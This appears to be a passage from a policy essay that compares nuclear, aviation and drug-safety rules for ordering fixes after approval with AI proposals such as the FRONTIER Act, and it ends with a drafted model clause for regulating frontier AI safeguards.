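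The institute found a weakness in OpenAI's blueprint that also matters for any backfit rule. The government would have to evaluate each model before release, but the developer could release it anyway if the evaluators missed their deadline, so how well the requirement worked would depend on the agency's staffing. A nuclear-style rule has a similar weakness after release, because the licensee does not have to do anything unless the agency makes a finding, and an overworked agency may never make one.

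Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI have agreements that let the government evaluate their models before and after release. This testing could supply the evidence for a backfit, but the agreements are voluntary and do not give the government the power to require changes to a model.

Nuclear law's case for caution in ordering changes is weaker for hosted AI models, mainly because they are cheap to change. If the NRC wrongly orders a filtered vent, the owner cannot recover the $15 million, whereas a developer wrongly ordered to block a topic can unblock it the following week. Users still lose help with that topic in the meantime, so the regulator should have to lift a mistaken measure promptly.

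Deliberate attackers also complicate the duty to give reasons. The NRC can publish a detailed account of a faulty valve without making it more likely to fail, but an AI regulator that published its testers' method would help attackers. The regulator therefore needs to be able to put technical details in a confidential annex.

### Three other regimes

| Regime | What starts it | Who has to show what | Part that cost plays |
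|---|---|---|---|
| US backfit rule | A new or changed requirement | The agency justifies the demand | None for compliance or adequate protection |
| US airworthiness directives | An unsafe condition that other aircraft of the same type probably share | The agency shows the condition, and an operator can show that another fix is good enough | Not part of the finding |
| US drug-label changes | New safety information | The agency gives notice, and the company proposes a change or explains why none is needed | Not part of the test |
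| British periodic safety reviews | The calendar, usually every ten years | The operator shows that it has done what is reasonably practicable | Excuses an improvement only if the cost is grossly disproportionate |

The Federal Aviation Administration issues an airworthiness directive when it finds an unsafe condition in an aircraft, engine or part and expects the same condition to exist or develop in others of the same design. This approach suits failed unlearning well. A regulator could demonstrate the failure on one model, find that others treated with the same method probably share it, and issue one directive for all of them. An airworthiness directive also binds whoever operates the aircraft. An AI equivalent could bind cloud companies that host copies of an open-weight model, which an order to the developer would not cover.

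The Boeing 737 MAX shows the danger of a weak interim measure. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018 after faulty sensor data caused the aircraft's software to push its nose down repeatedly. Nine days later the FAA issued an emergency directive that told airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual. The directive was quick and legally sound, but it relied on pilots to respond correctly within seconds. That December the agency estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its life, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA grounded the fleet only after a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019.

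The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) once had to negotiate changes to the warnings on drugs it had already approved. It spent more than a year discussing a heart-risk warning for the painkiller Vioxx with the drug's maker, Merck. In 2007 Congress gave the agency power to order such changes. After the FDA notifies a company of new safety information, the company has 30 days to propose a new label or explain why the old one should stay. Discussions can last another 30 days, and the FDA then has 15 days to issue an order. It can shorten these periods to protect public health.

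The 2007 law's definition of "new safety information" would suit AI because it covers a risk that the agency has learned of since approval, even through a new analysis of old data. A regulator that reread a developer's original test results and noticed a flaw could therefore act without showing that the earlier approval was a professional error.

To withdraw an animal drug, the FDA first has to produce evidence that raises serious questions about its safety, and the manufacturer then has to prove the drug is safe. In October 2000, the FDA proposed to withdraw Baytril, a poultry antibiotic, because it feared the drug was breeding resistant bacteria that infect people. Bayer, the manufacturer, contested the proposal, and Baytril stayed on sale until the withdrawal took effect in September 2005. An AI rule that shifts the burden of proof to the licensee also needs temporary restrictions that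 apply while the dispute is being decided.

A standard condition in British nuclear site licences requires the licensee to review its safety case periodically. The licensee compares an old plant with modern standards and makes whatever improvements are reasonably practicable. In a prosecution, the licensee must prove that doing more was not reasonably practicable, which is roughly the reverse of the American position.

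At Hunterston B in Scotland, inspectors in 2018 found about 370 cracks in the graphite core of one reactor, more than the 350 its safety case allowed. The reactor stayed shut until August 2020, when the regulator accepted a new safety case for a limited period of operation. Keeping a reactor shut is an expensive way to treat uncertainty, but it meant the owner had to explain why the cracks were not dangerous without anyone first having to show that they were.

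A ten-year review would be too infrequent for AI. A review with each major release, or every six months, could catch changes such as a customer-service update that undoes unlearning.

### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed US proposal borrows something from all of these regimes. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026 as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to committee the same day, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require the largest developers, those with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, to hire an independent verification organisation, a private auditor with a federal licence. Developers themselves would not need a licence.

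The auditor would judge whether the developer's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines this as enough mitigation for a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. Under nuclear law, the NRC may not weigh a reactor's benefits when it decides what adequate protection requires.

Suppose an auditor tests whether a model's benefits outweigh its risk, measuring both in money, and the model brings its users $10 billion of benefits a year. An attack that killed 10,000 people would cost about $130 billion at $13 million per life, so the model would pass as long as the yearly chance of such an attack stayed below about 1 in 13. It would still pass if its refusals failed and the chance rose from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. The test also compares total benefits with total risk, so a model could pass even if a cheap classifier would remove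 most of the danger.

Drug regulators routinely weigh benefits against harms, and accept worse side effects from a cancer drug than from a headache pill. But a patient gets both the benefit and the side effects, while people killed in an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model.

The bill deals better with the argument that attackers could get the same help elsewhere. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes information that the public can already get in a similar form, but only from a source "other than a foundation model". A developer therefore could not use that exclusion on the grounds that a rival's chatbot gives the same information. The developer might still argue that help from a downloadable model is "publicly available", a phrase used elsewhere in the definition without the qualification. The drafters should add the qualification there too.

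**When knowledge changes.** The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would review the minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks at least once a year. The Under Secretary would need to follow ordinary rulemaking procedure but would not have to pass anything like the backfit test. Auditors would report at least every six months. If new information led an auditor to decide that an earlier favourable finding was no longer valid, the auditor would have seven days to report it. The developer would then have 21 days to tell the Under Secretary how it was addressing the problem.

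Under this provision, an auditor would lose its licence if new technology made its methods obsolete. An auditor that still tested unlearning with direct questions in 2026, for example, would risk revocation. This is a good incentive, but it may be too severe to be credible. If only about five companies need auditors, there may be only two or three auditors, and an official will hesitate to close one because of a new research paper. Officials would probably make more use of a duty to update methods within 30 days, with revocation for auditors that refuse.

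Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, praises this design for keeping detailed technical standards out of the statute and calls the bill the most promising proposal so far. But the flexibility depends on the people who run the system. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a forum post, points out that the new Under Secretary would take on nearly all of the Act's responsibilities and expresses doubt that a new office would improve on the government's existing AI testing centre.

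The bill leaves a gap between an auditor's recommendations and emergency action. An auditor can recommend corrective action, and the developer must say in writing what it has done or intends to do. The bill does not expressly require the developer to carry out the recommendation, although it directs the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. For a danger that is serious but not imminent, this is weaker than an ordinary NRC order. Trahan proposed revisions on corrective orders in November 2026. To close the gap, a corrective order would need to bind the developer, set a deadline and state how much evidence the regulator must have.

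If a model presents an "imminent catastrophic risk", the Secretary of Commerce could issue an emergency order to suspend or restrict it. A provisional order could rest on a preliminary determination and would last at most 45 days. A final order would need written findings and would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new finding on current facts. The Secretary would not consider the developer's benefits and costs in the decision.

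The developer could apply for a hearing within 10 days, and the Secretary would have 30 days to decide. If both used all their time, the provisional order would have five days left. At the hearing, the Secretary would have to show "adequate evidence", the phrase the NRC uses for orders that take effect immediately. The Secretary would also choose the hearing officer, and no court could review a provisional order until there was a final order, except on constitutional grounds. The controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so a company in Anthropic's position could lose its product and get it back without a judge hearing its case.

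The bill would also have improved that episode by requiring every order to describe the dangerous circumstances, set a timeline, say what would end the restrictions, and describe a fix if one was possible. The Secretary would have to lift the order once the developer met those terms. The bill also makes this procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. Commerce could still try to avoid the procedure by naming a different ground, such as diversion to foreign military intelligence, the ground Secretary Lutnick gave in June.

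Final orders lapse, so they suit temporary restrictions better than a permanent duty to run a classifier. They would also do little about released weights, because an order would not bind a stranger who had already downloaded the model. It would cover modified copies, but it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who knowingly act in concert with them.

The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. The Under Secretary could raise this threshold and those for revenue and spending, but could not lower them. A change would take effect at least 180 days after publication and would apply only to later obligations. Because a higher threshold can only relieve developers, limiting the change to later obligations mainly stops them from escaping duties they already had.

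The one-way threshold is a mistake in a law meant to respond to changing knowledge. As training becomes more efficient, a developer may build an equally dangerous model with less computing power, and the Under Secretary could not bring it under the Act. A July 2026 Senate bill published by the Office of Senator Warner (2026) avoids this by covering models that perform well at seriously dangerous tasks "or could be modified to" do so. If brief retraining restored a model's hazardous knowledge, the bill would cover the model even if it had failed every direct question beforehand. However, a developer cannot be sure whether the law applies until someone has tested the model thoroughly.

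### Other plans in Congress

The SAFE AI Act, which three House members outlined on 19 November, would also require safety frameworks and incident reports. It would include civil penalties and a targeted emergency power to stop models that pose serious and immediate danger (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Representative Celeste Maloy, a Republican sponsor, said companies should be able to show they have "done their homework" before a system is widely used, which would put the burden of proof on the developer at the start.

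The sponsors have not yet published the bill's text, so it is unclear who would carry the burden after release. The outline would let states adopt stronger protections, whereas the FRONTIER Act would override state laws on frontier AI transparency, audits and incident reports. Under the outline, developers would face several regulators, each able to impose new requirements after the same safeguard failed.

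*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) relays a Reuters report that Senate negotiators have discussed a duty of care and a government power to block the release of unsafe models, with companies able to challenge a block in court. That power would be useful for open-weight models, since nobody can recall them, but it would not help with a hosted model found to be unsafe a month after its release.

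Congress responds slowly to new knowledge. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported that in August, a month after the act's introduction, one of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, was already seeking new language on containing AI systems because of an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A statute that leaves the technical standard to a regulator, and limits how the regulator may change it, would need fewer amendments of this kind.

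### A model clause

This clause assumes that the law requires developers to hold licences and that the regulator has published a test-based minimum standard, such as withstanding 40 hours of skilled attack for models above a certain capability. The time limits are suggestions.

> **1. New safety information.** A licensee must tell the Regulator within 72 hours if it learns that a safeguard in its licensing basis may not work. This duty also applies when the evidence comes from another developer's model or from new analysis of old data. The Regulator may not fine a licensee for a failure that the licensee discovers and promptly reports.

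The broad wording comes from the FDA's definition of new information, and the 72-hour deadline matches the one the FRONTIER Act sets for developers to report serious incidents. The protection from fines keeps developers testing their own safeguards, but they must still fix what they find.

> **2. Burden of proof.** If the Regulator gives written reasons for serious doubt about a safeguard, the licensee has 14 days to show that the model still meets the minimum standard.

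The regulator needs evidence to start the process, and a rumour or a hostile press release is not enough. The developer, which holds the weights and the logs, then has fourteen days to produce its own evidence. That is a short deadline, but a developer with a good classifier should already have most of what it needs, and the rule is aimed at developers without one.

> **3. Minimum standard.** If the licensee does not show this, the Regulator must require whatever restores the minimum standard. The Regulator may not consider the cost to the licensee or the commercial benefits of the model.

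This rule keeps the adequate-protection exception from nuclear law. It expressly excludes cost because courts may no longer infer that exclusion from silence, and it rejects the FRONTIER Act's weighing of benefits. The word "commercial" still allows a safety argument, for example that withdrawing a model would leave hospitals open to cyberattacks.

> **4. Interim measures.** On credible evidence of serious danger, the Regulator may impose a temporary measure immediately. The order must include the reasons for it and the conditions that will end it, and it lapses after 45 days unless the Regulator has made a full finding. The Regulator must test the measure within a week. The licensee may ask an independent officer to review the order within 15 days.

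The 45-day period comes from the FRONTIER Act. Independent review corrects the Act's weakest point, and the NRC's hearing officers already work to a similar timetable. The rule requires a test within a week because of the 737 MAX. Without interim measures, the burden of proof in paragraph 2 could leave a risk in place for years while the case is decided, as happened with Baytril.

> **5. Other improvements.** The Regulator may require any other safety improvement only if the improvement would increase protection substantially, and by enough to justify the cost to the licensee and to users. The Regulator must assess similar models together and publish its assumptions. It may impose these improvements no more than twice a year.

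This is the core of the backfit rule, and AI developers need it for the same reason reactor owners did. Assessing models together prevents each company from arguing that attackers would use another company's model instead. A break-even calculation would meet the duty to publish assumptions. The limit of two rounds a year slows the buildup of demands without delaying urgent repairs, which fall under paragraphs 3 and 4.

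> **6. Choice of method.** The licensee may choose how to comply, unless the Regulator explains why only one method will work.

Developers know their systems better than the regulator does. Commerce's unworkable nationality test in June 2026 is a fair example of what happens when an agency chooses the method in a hurry.

> **7. Later models and copies.** A requirement under this section also applies to the licensee's later models that rely on the same safeguard, and to any company that offers the public access to a copy after receiving notice.

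A developer may retire a model before finishing the repair, so the requirement has to apply to the safeguard rather than to a particular model. The reference to copies follows the logic of airworthiness directives. It would cover cloud companies but not a person running the model at home, so a licence to release weights should depend on tests that involve retraining the model.

> **8. Deadlines for the Regulator.** Anyone may petition the Regulator to act on new safety information, and the Regulator must answer in writing within 30 days. The Regulator must review the minimum standard at least once a year. A change to the standard applies only to conduct after the change takes effect.

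The public can already petition the NRC for a backfit, but the nuclear rule sets no deadline for considering whether one is needed. Under this paragraph, a researcher who has broken a safeguard could force the regulator to answer. The yearly review follows the FRONTIER Act, and the paragraph's last sentence keeps the regulator within the limits on retroactive rules.
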